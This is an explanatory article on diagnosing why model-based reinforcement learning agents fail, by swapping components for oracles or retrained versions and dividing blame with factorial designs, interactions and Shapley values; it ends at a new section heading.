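# Swapping Components to Find Why Model-Based Agents Fail

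## The parts of a model-based agent and what it means to swap one

A model-based agent is a computer program that learns a model of its surroundings from experience, uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, scores those results and chooses an action based on the scores. Researchers have built such agents for board games, video games and robot control. When an agent fails in an unfamiliar situation, the failure alone rarely shows which part went wrong. A common way to find out is to replace one part, leave the others unchanged and measure how the agent's performance changes.

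In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play Minipacman, a toy version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 fixed mazes and were then tested in new ones, where ghosts chase the agent but occasionally move at random. If one of these agents walks down a corridor in a new maze and into a ghost, any of four faults could be responsible, and a recording of the game would look the same in each case. The agent may have predicted that the ghost would turn the other way. It may have predicted the collision but expected points for it, as if it had just eaten a pill that makes ghosts edible. It may have overestimated the value of reaching the far end of the corridor, so that the risk looked worth taking. Or its estimates may all have been sound, but it never considered turning round.

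### States, rewards and components

Reinforcement learning, the field of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a standard vocabulary for such a game, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in full. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$: here the maze, the food and the positions of everyone in it. The agent picks an action $a_t$, of which Minipacman has five. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and pays a reward $r_t$, which is just a number. The agent's aim is the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

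$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Hamrick and colleagues set it to 0.97 in Minipacman, so a point ten steps away is worth about 0.74 of a point now, and a point fifty steps away about 0.22. Distant rewards still matter, but few planners look fifty steps ahead, so the agent needs a way to estimate the rewards beyond the planner's reach.

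Agents often receive an observation, such as a screen image, instead of the state. The observation can leave out part of the state. For example, a few frames of Ms. Pac-Man do not show when the edible ghosts will turn dangerous again. Most agents in this literature can be described using six components, though few have all six.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Recent observations | An internal state |
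| Transition model (or dynamics model) | A state and an action | The next state |
| Reward predictor | A state and an action | The immediate reward |
| Value function | A state | An estimate of the return from there on |
| Policy prior | A state | A probability for each action, as a first guess at what is good |
| Search procedure | The current state, plus the outputs of the other components | An action to take |

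Some agents use a Q-function, a value function that takes an action as well as a state. The components are also less separate in code than in the table. One neural network may produce both the next state and the reward, or both the value and the policy prior, so an experimenter replacing one output has to decide what to do with the other.

### Three ways of joining them

Murphy divides model-based agents by when they use the model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model before every move. In background planning, it uses the model during training to generate data for training a policy, a rule that maps states directly to actions. MuZero and the sampling planners below plan at decision time, although MuZero also trains on the results of its search. Dyna-style agents plan in the background.

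*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero learns a substitute for the perfect simulator of the game's rules that its predecessor, AlphaZero, used for search. It has three learned functions. The encoder $h$ turns past observations into a hidden state $s^0$. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, so it is both the transition model and the reward predictor. The function $f$ takes any hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value. Applying $g$ repeatedly unrolls an imagined future without generating any game screens. MuZero's model is value-equivalent, meaning that its hidden states are trained only to yield correct rewards, values and policies and need not represent the real state.

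MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures from the current position. The root is $s^0$, and each branch is an action. Each run through the tree, called a simulation, has three stages.

In *selection*, the search walks down from the root through the part of the tree that it has already built. At every node it takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

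Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return found so far after action $a$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1; $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that action; and $P(s,a)$ is the action's policy prior. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, so in a small search the last bracket is very nearly 1.25. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for actions that have a high prior but that the search has rarely tried.

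*Expansion* begins when the walk reaches an action that the search has not tried from the current node. MuZero calls $g$ once to get the reward and the new hidden state, calls $f$ once to get that state's value and prior, and adds the state to the tree as a new node.

In *backup*, the search carries the result back to the root. For a path of $l$ actions the estimate at the root is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v$$

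where the $r$'s are predicted rewards and $v$ is the value of the new node. Each action along the path folds its own version of this sum into its average $Q$ and adds one to its count $N$. When the simulations run out, MuZero chooses among the actions at the root according to how often the search tried them, makes one real move and starts again.

A low policy prior can keep the search from trying a good action. Hamrick and colleagues gave their Minipacman agents 10 simulations per move. Before the tenth, the visit counts at the root add up to 9, so an untried action with a prior of 0.3 has a bonus of about 1.1, while one with a prior of 0.02 has a bonus of 0.075. Almost any action with a decent average value will beat the low-prior action, so the search may never try it. Turning around in the maze could be such an action. The failure would then appear in the search even though the prior caused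 it.

The search also produces training data. MuZero trains $h$, $g$ and $f$ jointly to match the observed rewards, the policies produced by the search, and returns that combine observed rewards with the search's value estimates. Each component therefore learns partly from the output of the others.

Dyna-style agents follow a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) breaks the original loop into four steps. The agent makes a real move and updates its Q-function on the result. It updates its model on the same result. It then picks a state that it has visited before, takes the action that its current policy suggests there, and lets the model supply the outcome. Finally it updates the Q-function on this invented experience exactly as if it were real. The update is the same both times:

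$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The Q-learning update moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, so an error in the predicted next state $s'$ enters the Q-function directly and stays there until later updates correct it.

Newer versions use neural networks and let the model run for several steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) draws starting states from the agent's real experience, runs the current policy from each for a few steps inside the model, and trains the policy and its value function on the resulting transitions. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), on controlling heating and ventilation in buildings, alternates one real episode with a batch of these rollouts. It keeps the rollouts far shorter than the episode because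 the model's errors accumulate with each step. Value-expansion agents are similar, but they use the model to improve the targets from which the value function learns. In the plain Dyna design, the policy acts without the model once training ends.

A sampling planner may have no policy at all. It proposes many sequences of actions, runs each through the model and keeps the best. The simplest version, random shooting, does this once. The cross-entropy method repeats it and narrows the proposals each time:

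1. Start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over sequences of $H$ actions, and draw, say, 500 sequences from it.
2. Roll each sequence out in the transition model and add up the predicted rewards, often with a value estimate for the last state.
3. Keep the 50 or so sequences that score best, the elite set.
4. Refit the mean and spread of the distribution to the elite set, and draw again.

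After a few rounds the planner executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Replanning at every step is called model-predictive control. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that fresh observations make up for some of the model's prediction errors. The planner can also score sequences without using rewards. In *Bilinear World Models*, Pariente, Boero and colleagues (2026) score a sequence by how far its predicted end state lies from a goal state, plus a penalty for large actions. They also point out that the planner needs a great many model evaluations because it treats the model as a black box and does not use its derivatives.

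### Three kinds of swap

An oracle is a ground-truth replacement for a learned component, and oracle substitution means putting one in while the rest of the agent stays the same. The game's own simulator can replace the transition model, and the true scoring rule can replace the reward predictor. A true value function is harder to get because someone has to compute the returns. Hamrick and colleagues warn that their simulator leaks information in Ms. Pac-Man, because it tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent's observations do not show. No learned model could be as good as an oracle of that kind, so a comparison with it overstates what better learning would achieve.

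The simplest experiment puts the oracle in *at test time*. The experimenters train the agent as usual, freeze it, replace one component and run the agent again on the same task. Hamrick and colleagues did this when they let trained MuZero agents search with the simulator instead of the learned model. This tests whether the agent would have done better if that one component had been correct and the others had stayed as trained. In the corridor, the agent would get correct odds for the ghost's next move but would still judge the resulting positions with its old value function. Experimenters also use such an oracle to keep one component's errors from affecting a comparison of others. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) gives its cross-entropy planner the environment's true reward function, so that errors in a learned reward predictor cannot affect the comparison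 between transition models.

Replacing a component with an oracle *during training* tests what the agent would have learned if that component had never erred. Everything that learns from the component's output then learns from correct data. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The experiment replaces the learned model with the true dynamics while the policy trains. The resulting policy and value function will differ from the original agent's, so a change in score reflects both the better component and what they learned from it.

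*Retraining one part* uses new data instead of an oracle. For example, experimenters train the transition model on data from the new mazes while keeping the encoder, value function and policy prior frozen. They learn whether the transition model can acquire what it lacked, and whether the agent recovers when it does. This is one form of retraining ablation, a term that also covers retraining a whole agent with a component removed or altered. Hamrick and colleagues ran several of these whole-agent ablations. One variant of MuZero used the deep search to compute training targets but never to choose a move, and another had an extra training objective that made its model reconstruct the observations. Because MuZero's parts train together, changing one in such an experiment also alters the others.

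The agent's design limits which swaps make sense. Replacing the model of a plain Dyna-style agent at test time does nothing, because the agent no longer uses it. Only an oracle during training can show how much the model's errors reduce performance. For a cross-entropy planner with no learned policy or value function and a model trained on a fixed dataset, swapping in an oracle during training is the same experiment as doing so at test time, because nothing else has learned from the model's predictions. In MuZero, both swaps are possible and can give different results.

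### Three senses of "off-distribution"

A component is off-distribution when its input is unlike the data it was trained on. This can happen in three ways in a model-based agent, and writers do not always say which one they mean.

The most familiar case is an *unseen level*. Murphy distinguishes generalizing across environments from generalizing across states within one environment, and a game with randomly generated levels requires generalizing across environments. Some unseen levels are more novel than others. The Minipacman generator creates corridors with a standard maze algorithm, removes walls with a probability of 0.3 and picks a random number of ghosts, so a new maze from it is unfamiliar only in its details. Hamrick and colleagues also tested their agents on the game's standard maze, which was designed by hand and which the training mazes were not meant to resemble.

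An *unseen action* can arise even in a familiar maze. A competent agent avoids ghosts, so its experience includes few cases of walking towards one, and the transition model and value function must both extrapolate to predict the outcome. But search is meant to evaluate actions that the agent would not otherwise take. MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy prior, which learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in the training games. A cross-entropy planner that samples from a broad distribution lacks this protection, though some planners add proposals from a policy prior to the random ones.

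*Model-generated states* are the third source. In a rollout, the transition model takes its own last output as its next input. A small error at the first step makes the input to the second slightly wrong, and after several steps the predicted state may be one that the real game could never produce, such as a ghost halfway inside a wall. The value function then has to estimate the value of a state that has no true value. Dyna-style training can also add drift. Janner and colleagues describe how a changing policy reaches states that the earlier policy never visited when it collected the model's training data. These states may be possible in the real environment, but the model wasn't trained on them.

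All three problems can occur in the same corridor, and a single swap may not fix them all. Using the true simulator in the search removes the ghost inside the wall, because every state in the tree is now real. But the value function must still evaluate positions in a maze it wasn't trained on, reached by moves the agent rarely made.

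## How blame is calculated and why the shares need not add up

Putting the true simulator into that agent might therefore hardly change its score, and an experimenter who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the transition model was fine. To avoid this, experimenters test replacements in combination. If the transitions (T), rewards (R) and values (V) can each be learned or true, there are eight possible agents, and running all eight makes a full factorial design. The scores in this example are invented:

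| Components replaced with the truth | Success on unfamiliar levels |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| T | 22% |
| R | 20% |
| V | 25% |
| T and R | 24% |
| T and V | 70% |
| R and V | 30% |
| T, R and V | 90% |

Replacing all three components raises success by 70 points. The last 10 points have some other explanation, such as a poor search or levels that no player could reliably win. The experimenter still has to decide how much of the 70 to blame on each component.

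### Dividing the 70 points

Let $v(S)$ be the success rate when the components in the set $S$ are true and the rest are learned, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components. The *one-at-a-time gain* from component $i$ is the improvement over the original agent when only that component is true:

$$g_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$$

The gains are 2 points for T, 0 for R and 5 for V. Together they cover 7 of the 70 points.

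The *leave-one-out loss* starts from the fully repaired agent and puts one learned component back:

$$\ell_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The losses are 60 points for T, 20 for R and 66 for V. They sum to 146, more than twice the total to be explained.

Both sums miss 70 because the components interact. The interaction between T and V, with the rewards left as learned, is

$$I_{TV} = v(\{T,V\}) - v(\{T\}) - v(\{V\}) + v(\emptyset) = 70 - 22 - 25 + 20 = 43$$

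Correct positions and good judgement of them each help the agent little without the other. The same formula gives an interaction of 2 between T and R and 5 between R and V. With true rewards, the interaction between T and V rises from 43 to 56, so the three-way interaction is 13. The separate gains, pairwise interactions and three-way interaction add up to $7 + 50 + 13 = 70$.

One-at-a-time gains leave out all 63 points of interaction. Leave-one-out losses include each interaction in full for every component involved, so their sum counts the pairwise points twice and the three-way points three times: $7 + 2 \times 50 + 3 \times 13 = 146$.

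The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, always divides the total exactly. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) applies it to faults by treating possible repairs as the players in a game:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Calculating each component's share by hand means listing the six orders in which someone could repair the three components, then averaging how much that component's repair adds across them. Repairing T adds 2 points in the two orders where it comes first, 4 when it follows only R, 45 when it follows only V, and 60 in the two orders where it comes last, for an average of 28.8.

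| Component | One-at-a-time gain | Leave-one-out loss | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 60 | 28.8 |
| R | 0 | 20 | 7.8 |
| V | 5 | 66 | 33.3 |
| Sum | 7 | 146 | 70 (before rounding) |

The one-at-a-time gains, which are small for all three components, are the figures to use when an engineer has time to fix only one. If the plan is to fix everything, the leave-one-out losses are more useful because they show how many points are lost by skipping one repair. The Shapley value is useful to someone who has to divide the total among the components and has no reason to prefer one order of repair. It splits each interaction equally among the components involved. This is a fairness rule that does not predict the result of any particular repair, and no repair in the table adds 28.8 points.

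None of these numbers identifies a single cause, because the transition model is responsible for 2 points or 60 depending on the state of the other components. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of financial agents that receive faulty messages, also looks for the smallest set of messages that removes the loss when repaired together. In the invented example, reaching 70% success requires repairing T and V, and reaching 90% requires repairing all three. The smallest set is often the more practical result, though it depends on the experimenter's target.

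Interactions can also be negative. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) considers a language-model agent that fails only if two of its steps both go wrong. Repairing either step prevents the failure, so each one-at-a-time gain equals the whole loss, and the two gains add up to twice the loss. Starting from the repaired agent, putting back either error alone does no harm, so both leave-one-out losses are zero. The Shapley value assigns half the loss to each step. Shah tested an estimator on a synthetic process of this kind, with a third step that did nothing. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two faulty steps and about zero to the third; the correct total was 0.91.

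### A factorial on a working agent

Complete factorials are rare, but Alzahrani (2026) ran one in *Verify Claims, Not Scores* on an agent that manages an investment portfolio in a simulated market. The market switches between hidden regimes (bull, stagnation and crisis). The agent infers the regime, a generator produces possible returns for the next period, and an optimizer chooses the portfolio. The generator acts as a transition model and the optimizer as a planner.

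The generator's output affects the optimizer through the average returns, the covariance of returns and the full set of scenarios. Alzahrani tested all eight combinations of replacing these with data from the correct regime, and measured the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. The original agent scored 0.635. Correct averages alone added 0.020, correct scenarios alone added 0.079 and correct covariance alone added nothing, but averages and scenarios together added 0.221. By the formula above, their interaction is 0.122, over half of the 0.218 that all three replacements recovered. But the experiment used only six random seeds, and the 95% interval for Alzahrani's interaction estimate includes zero. The results support replacing averages and scenarios together, but it remains unclear whether the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains.

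Another of Alzahrani's swaps shows why a null result does not rule out a component as a cause of failure. Giving the generator the true regime instead of the agent's often poor guess changed the Sharpe ratio by 0.041 ± 0.153. But even with the correct regime, the generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between bull markets and crises. Better regime detection could not help much while the generator made so little use of the regime, so Alzahrani recorded the effect of detection as unresolved.

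### When two errors cancel

Repairing a component can also lower the score. Suppose the agent in the maze can take a safe route worth 10 points or a corridor where a ghost may catch it. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of getting through the corridor and earning 16 points, and it earns nothing if caught. The corridor is therefore worth 8 points on average, less than the safe route.

The agent's transition model underestimates the chance of getting through the corridor, at 30%, and its value function overestimates the value of the far end, at 30 points. The product is 9, less than the safe route's 10, so the agent correctly takes the safe route. If an experimenter corrects only the transition model, the estimate rises to 15 and the agent enters the corridor, which lowers its expected score from 10 to 8. Correcting the value function as well brings the estimate down to 8, and the agent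 returns to the safe route. Correcting both components leaves the expected score unchanged, yet the Shapley values are −1 for the transition model and +1 for the value function.

In *From Outcomes to Components*, Ye and Hu (2026) measured this effect in repairs proposed by language models. Each repair had two parts: which records to change, and how to change them. The researchers had planted the faults, so they knew the correct version of each part and could test all four combinations of proposed and correct parts. In the database tests, correcting only the change made 17 of 108 repairs worse, and all 17 included some records that were not faulty. In one case, a model selected a whole category of records although the fault affected only part of it, and proposed cutting the amounts by 7.7%. The correct cut of 25.4% restored the faulty records but damaged the sound ones more than the smaller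 cut did.

In 6 of 114 repairs in Ye and Hu's traffic tests, each correction alone made the result worse, but both together improved it. Positive interactions were far more common, with 76 cases. The frequency of harmful corrections also depends heavily on the agent, as one model produced 15 of the 17 in the database tests. The tests corrected parts of a single proposed action rather than a transition model and a value function, so these rates do not carry over to model-based agents. The results do show that cancelling errors occur outside invented examples.

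The problem is older than language-model agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes an image-captioning system with separate components for detecting objects, writing captions and ranking them. People corrected the output of individual components to simulate better ones. The study lists non-monotonic error propagation, where improving one component can make the final result worse, as one reason blame is hard to assign.

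### A bound for planning with imperfect parts

Theory offers another way to compare model error with value error. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, study an agent that plans $H$ steps ahead in a learned model and adds a learned value for the final state. Their theorem limits how far its expected return $J^{\pi_{H,\hat V}}$ can fall below the best possible return $J^{\pi^*}$:

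$$J^{\pi^*} - J^{\pi_{H,\hat V}} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \epsilon_v\right]$$

$$C = R_{\max}\,\epsilon_m \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\gamma^t + \gamma^H H\,\epsilon_m V_{\max}$$

Here $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error of the value function in any state. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions and the truth, which is the most they can differ in the probability of any set of next states. The search error $\epsilon_p$ is how far the planner's sequence falls short of the best one under its own model and values. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and value estimates between 0 and $V_{\max}$. There is no term for reward errors because the theorem assumes that the planner uses the true rewards. The proof also assumes that the agent carries out all $H$ actions before planning again, whereas most planners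 replan after every action.

The value error counts for less as the horizon grows, because discounting multiplies it by $\gamma^H$. The formula for $C$ seems to make the model error count for more. But if $V_{\max}$ is the largest return that the rewards allow, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the sum simplifies to

$$C = \frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}\,\epsilon_m$$

The factor $1-\gamma^H$ then cancels, and the model's contribution to the bound is $2\gamma R_{\max}\epsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$ at every horizon. The weight moves towards the model only because the value term shrinks. With the Minipacman discount of 0.97, a model error of 0.01, a value error of a tenth of $V_{\max}$ and a perfect search, the terms are as follows, in units of $R_{\max}$:

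| Horizon $H$ | Value term | Model term | Model's part of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215.6 | 21.6 | 9% |
| 10 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 54% |
| 20 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 73% |
| 50 | 1.9 | 21.6 | 92% |

These percentages are not shares of blame. No agent here can lose more than $V_{\max}$, or 33.3 units, so the bound of 237 at a horizon of 1 is uninformative, at about seven times the largest possible loss. The theorem uses the worst error in any state, but a particular agent may never visit that state or may choose the right action despite the error. The bound also adds its terms, so reducing any one error always lowers it. It therefore cannot represent the corridor, where a better transition model led to a worse score. Janner and colleagues likewise called their own worst-case analysis of Dyna-style training "overly pessimistic" in practice.

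The bound is more useful for deciding which designs to try. It implies that a planner with a short horizon and no value function could do very badly, because it in effect values every final state at zero. Such a planner performed poorly in experiments by Sikchi and colleagues. But the benefit of planning varied widely between tasks. When they added lookahead to one agent trained on fixed datasets, its score rose by 76% on a simulated hopping robot and by 0.5% on a running one.

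### Early experiments on models and planners

William Whitney and Rob Fergus tried to separate the two experimentally in *Understanding the Asymptotic Performance of Model-Based RL Methods* (2018). They asked why model-based agents ended up with lower scores than model-free agents, which learn to act without predicting the environment. Through ablations on two simulated robot tasks, they found that planning over longer horizons than usual was important. They also built a model that predicts a distant state directly from the current state and a long sequence of actions, without feeding its own predictions back in at every step. This kind of experiment relates model accuracy to performance, but even its best model is learned, so it cannot show how well the same planner would do with no model error.

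Tingwu Wang and colleagues made that comparison in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Alongside agents with learned models, they ran random shooting and the cross-entropy method on the environment's true dynamics. Agents with learned models levelled off well below the true-dynamics planners even after much more training, a problem the researchers call the dynamics bottleneck. Using the true dynamics also let them test the search by itself. With a fixed number of candidate sequences, horizons of about 20 to 40 steps worked best, and longer ones often did worse, whether the dynamics were learned or true. Model error cannot explain the decline under the true dynamics, which probably happens because the same number of candidates covers much less of the space of long sequences.

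A large gap between learned and true dynamics does not by itself identify the mechanism. *Planning with Exploration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes the bottleneck mainly to errors in the estimated total reward of a planned trajectory and proposes more exploration as the remedy. But that total depends on both the predicted states and how the agent scores them, so an error in it could come from either. Differences in training data also complicate the comparison between the two planners, because an agent with a worse model collects different experience. Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, avoided this by training all their models on data from a model-free agent in five simulated control domains. They then varied the model's design and compared planning with each version to planning with the simulator.

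### How much data the comparisons need

Small effects take many episodes to measure. If the experimenter in the invented example ran each agent for 100 independent episodes, the 95% interval around T's 2-point gain would run from about −9 to 13. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,200 episodes per agent. An interaction combines four scores, so it carries the noise of all four. With 100 episodes per agent, its margin would be about 17 points, but the 43-point interaction would still be clear.

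Training the same design with another random seed can produce different errors, so a claim about the design needs agents trained with several seeds. Running more episodes does not make up for having too few agents. If components are swapped only at test time, the experimenter can train one agent per seed and run all eight versions of it. If an oracle is used during training, the experimenter must train each version separately for every seed. Alzahrani estimates that 20 to 30 paired seeds would settle the interaction that six could not. All versions should also share a baseline. Two of Alzahrani's experiments started from separately trained agents that scored 0.465 and 0.635, so their results cannot be compared directly.

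Pairing reduces the noise. The experimenter starts every version on the same levels, from the same positions and with the same random numbers for the ghosts. For two versions with scores $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

When two versions play the same levels, a hard level lowers both scores, which raises their covariance and makes the estimated difference more precise. This benefit can fade once the versions choose different actions and their games diverge. Shah notes that this divergence makes shared random numbers hard to arrange for language-model agents. Experimenters also need to keep the paired scores for each seed to calculate an interval for the difference. Alzahrani's figures imply that correct averages added 0.142 once the scenarios were correct, but that estimate has no interval because the paired scores no longer existed.

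A limit on the score can create an interaction by itself. Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time, and each of two repairs independently removes seven-eighths of its failures. Either repair alone raises success from 20% to 90%, and both together raise it to 98.75%. The interaction is −61.25 percentage points, even though each repair removes the same fraction of failures with or without the other. A test can also leave no room for an improvement to appear. In Alzahrani's market, perfect knowledge of the regime raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.07, with a margin of 0.08, when the agent could only switch between two fixed portfolios. It raised the ratio by 0.28, with the same margin, when the agent could choose separate weights for each regime.

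The number of comparisons grows quickly too. Three components give seven comparisons with the original agent. If none of the replacements had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. Experimenters can limit such false alarms by choosing a few main comparisons before they see the scores and correcting the significance threshold for the rest. Six components would need 64 agents, and an exact Shapley calculation would use the scores of all of them. Shah's estimator needs fewer scores because it samples orders of the steps, but its estimates are noisier.

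## How a swapped-in part disturbs the parts around it

In a frozen swap, the untouched components keep their weights, but the swap changes their inputs. This change is called substitution-induced shift. For example, if a reward predictor has only received states from a learned transition model, replacing that model with a simulator gives the predictor different states, about which it may have learned nothing. The shift is a particular danger when components have trained together, because each may have adapted to the others' mistakes.

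### A step that is too long

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 in a corridor and has to walk to a goal at the end, at position 5.0. Each real step covers 1.0, so the walk takes five steps. The learned transition model predicts 1.2 per step and ignores the wall behind the goal, so it predicts that the agent will be at 6.0 after five steps. The reward predictor was trained on these predicted positions, paired with the rewards the agent really received. The real reward always came when the predicted position was 6.0, so the reward predictor now predicts a reward only within 0.1 of 6.0. The planner considers walks of up to five steps. If one has a predicted reward, the agent carries it out in full, and otherwise it stays put.

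The agent succeeds from its usual start because its dynamics model and reward predictor together correctly predict a reward after five steps. If it starts at 2.0, three steps from the goal, the model predicts positions of 3.2, 4.4, 5.6, 6.8 and 8.0. None is close enough to 6.0 for the reward predictor to predict a reward, so the agent stays put. If an experimenter then swaps in the true dynamics, the predicted positions become 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0, where the wall stops the agent. The agent still stays put because the reward predictor predicts no reward at 5.0.

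| Transition model | Reward predictor | Start at 0 | Start at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Original | Succeeds | Fails |
| True | Original | Fails | Fails |
| Learned | Retrained on true positions | Fails | Fails |
| True | Retrained on true positions | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The original fault is the overlong step in the learned dynamics, which gave the reward predictor the wrong target. Someone who tested only the first swap from the new start would see no change and wrongly conclude that the dynamics were not at fault. From the usual start, the true dynamics would even look worse than the learned ones. Retraining the reward predictor on true positions, using only walks from the usual start, moves the target to 5.0, and the agent then succeeds from both starts. The example resembles the cancelling errors in the maze, except that this reward predictor was accurate on every input it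 had trained on.

### Evidence from systems of learned parts

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot agent in simulation and then updated only its transition model on real data. When they also updated the encoder but kept the reward predictor and value function frozen, performance collapsed completely. They attribute this to internal states outside the range the frozen parts were trained on. Their standard method avoids the problem because the frozen encoder supplies the transition model's training targets, which keeps the new predictions in a form the other parts can use.

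Separately trained components can depend on each other too. For the captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, the corrections covered 1,000 images, and paid workers judged the resulting captions:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the ranker helped more. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so the totals show little sign of components interfering with each other, though individual images do. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer next to a teddy bear with glasses. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse because the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and produced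 a sentence about a person instead. Correcting only the detected activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, and also lowered ratings for fluency and common sense. The full set of corrections and judgements cost $1,850.

Retraining the neighbours does not always cure the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a component better by its own measure but makes a later component worse, even after the later one has retrained. They explain it by splitting up the later component's avoidable error. Let $u$ be the earlier component, $w$ the later one and $L$ the expected loss on the later one's task. Then

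$$L(w \circ u) - L(w^*) = \underbrace{L(w^\dagger \circ u) - L(w^*)}_{\text{upstream}} + \underbrace{L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ u) - L(w^\dagger \circ u)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(w \circ u) - L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ u)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here $w^*$ is the best possible predictor, $w^\dagger$ is the best one that works from the output of $u$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ is the best one of the type the designers chose, such as a linear classifier. The upstream error is large when $u$ loses information that the task needs. The approximation error is large when the chosen type is too simple to use what $u$ provides, and the estimation error is large when there is too little data to find the best predictor of that type. An update to $u$ can lower $u$'s own error and still raise any of these terms. If two earlier components feed the later one, there is also a compatibility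 error, because the best version of either depends on the other's errors.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. One network estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the two images, which gives its distance. Detectors then work from the resulting 3D points. A new training objective reduced the disparity network's error from 1.28 to 1.21. The table gives the average precision of two detector designs, where higher is better:

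| Source of disparities | Cars, Point-RCNN | Cars, Frustum PointNet | Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 39.9 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 43.0 |
| Improved network | 38.8 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 43.1 |
| Ground truth | 68.1 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 62.2 |

The scores have no error bars, so the losses of about a point on cars could be noise, but the 7-point loss on pedestrians is harder to dismiss. If the car losses are real, the likely cause is that the improved network lost accuracy at long range, where most of the cars were. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities should have helped. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained Point-RCNN on nearby pedestrians alone, the improved disparities raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

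Swapping in the ground truth raised every score by at least 19 points, so an oracle can produce a large gain even where a modest real improvement does harm. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) rules out such harm by assuming, for its analysis, that a better model in one module can only help the others. *Optimas* (2025) instead starts from the observation that individually well-tuned components may still work badly together.

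*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found much less disruption in a robot task. The study divided two-armed peg insertion into four phases and trained four versions of the controller for each phase, differing only in random seed. One controller for the reaching phase was far better than the rest. It achieved 71% success with the other controllers from its own seed, and 68%, 74% and 77% with those from the other three seeds, so mixing seeds did no visible harm. The disruption was probably smaller than with Levy and colleagues' encoder because these controllers work from the robot's physical state rather than a learned code. The study also shows that an average can hide the effect of a swap. Exchanging reaching controllers changed success by between −59 and +55 points, but the mean change was indistinguishable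 from zero.

### When the oracle supplies more than accuracy

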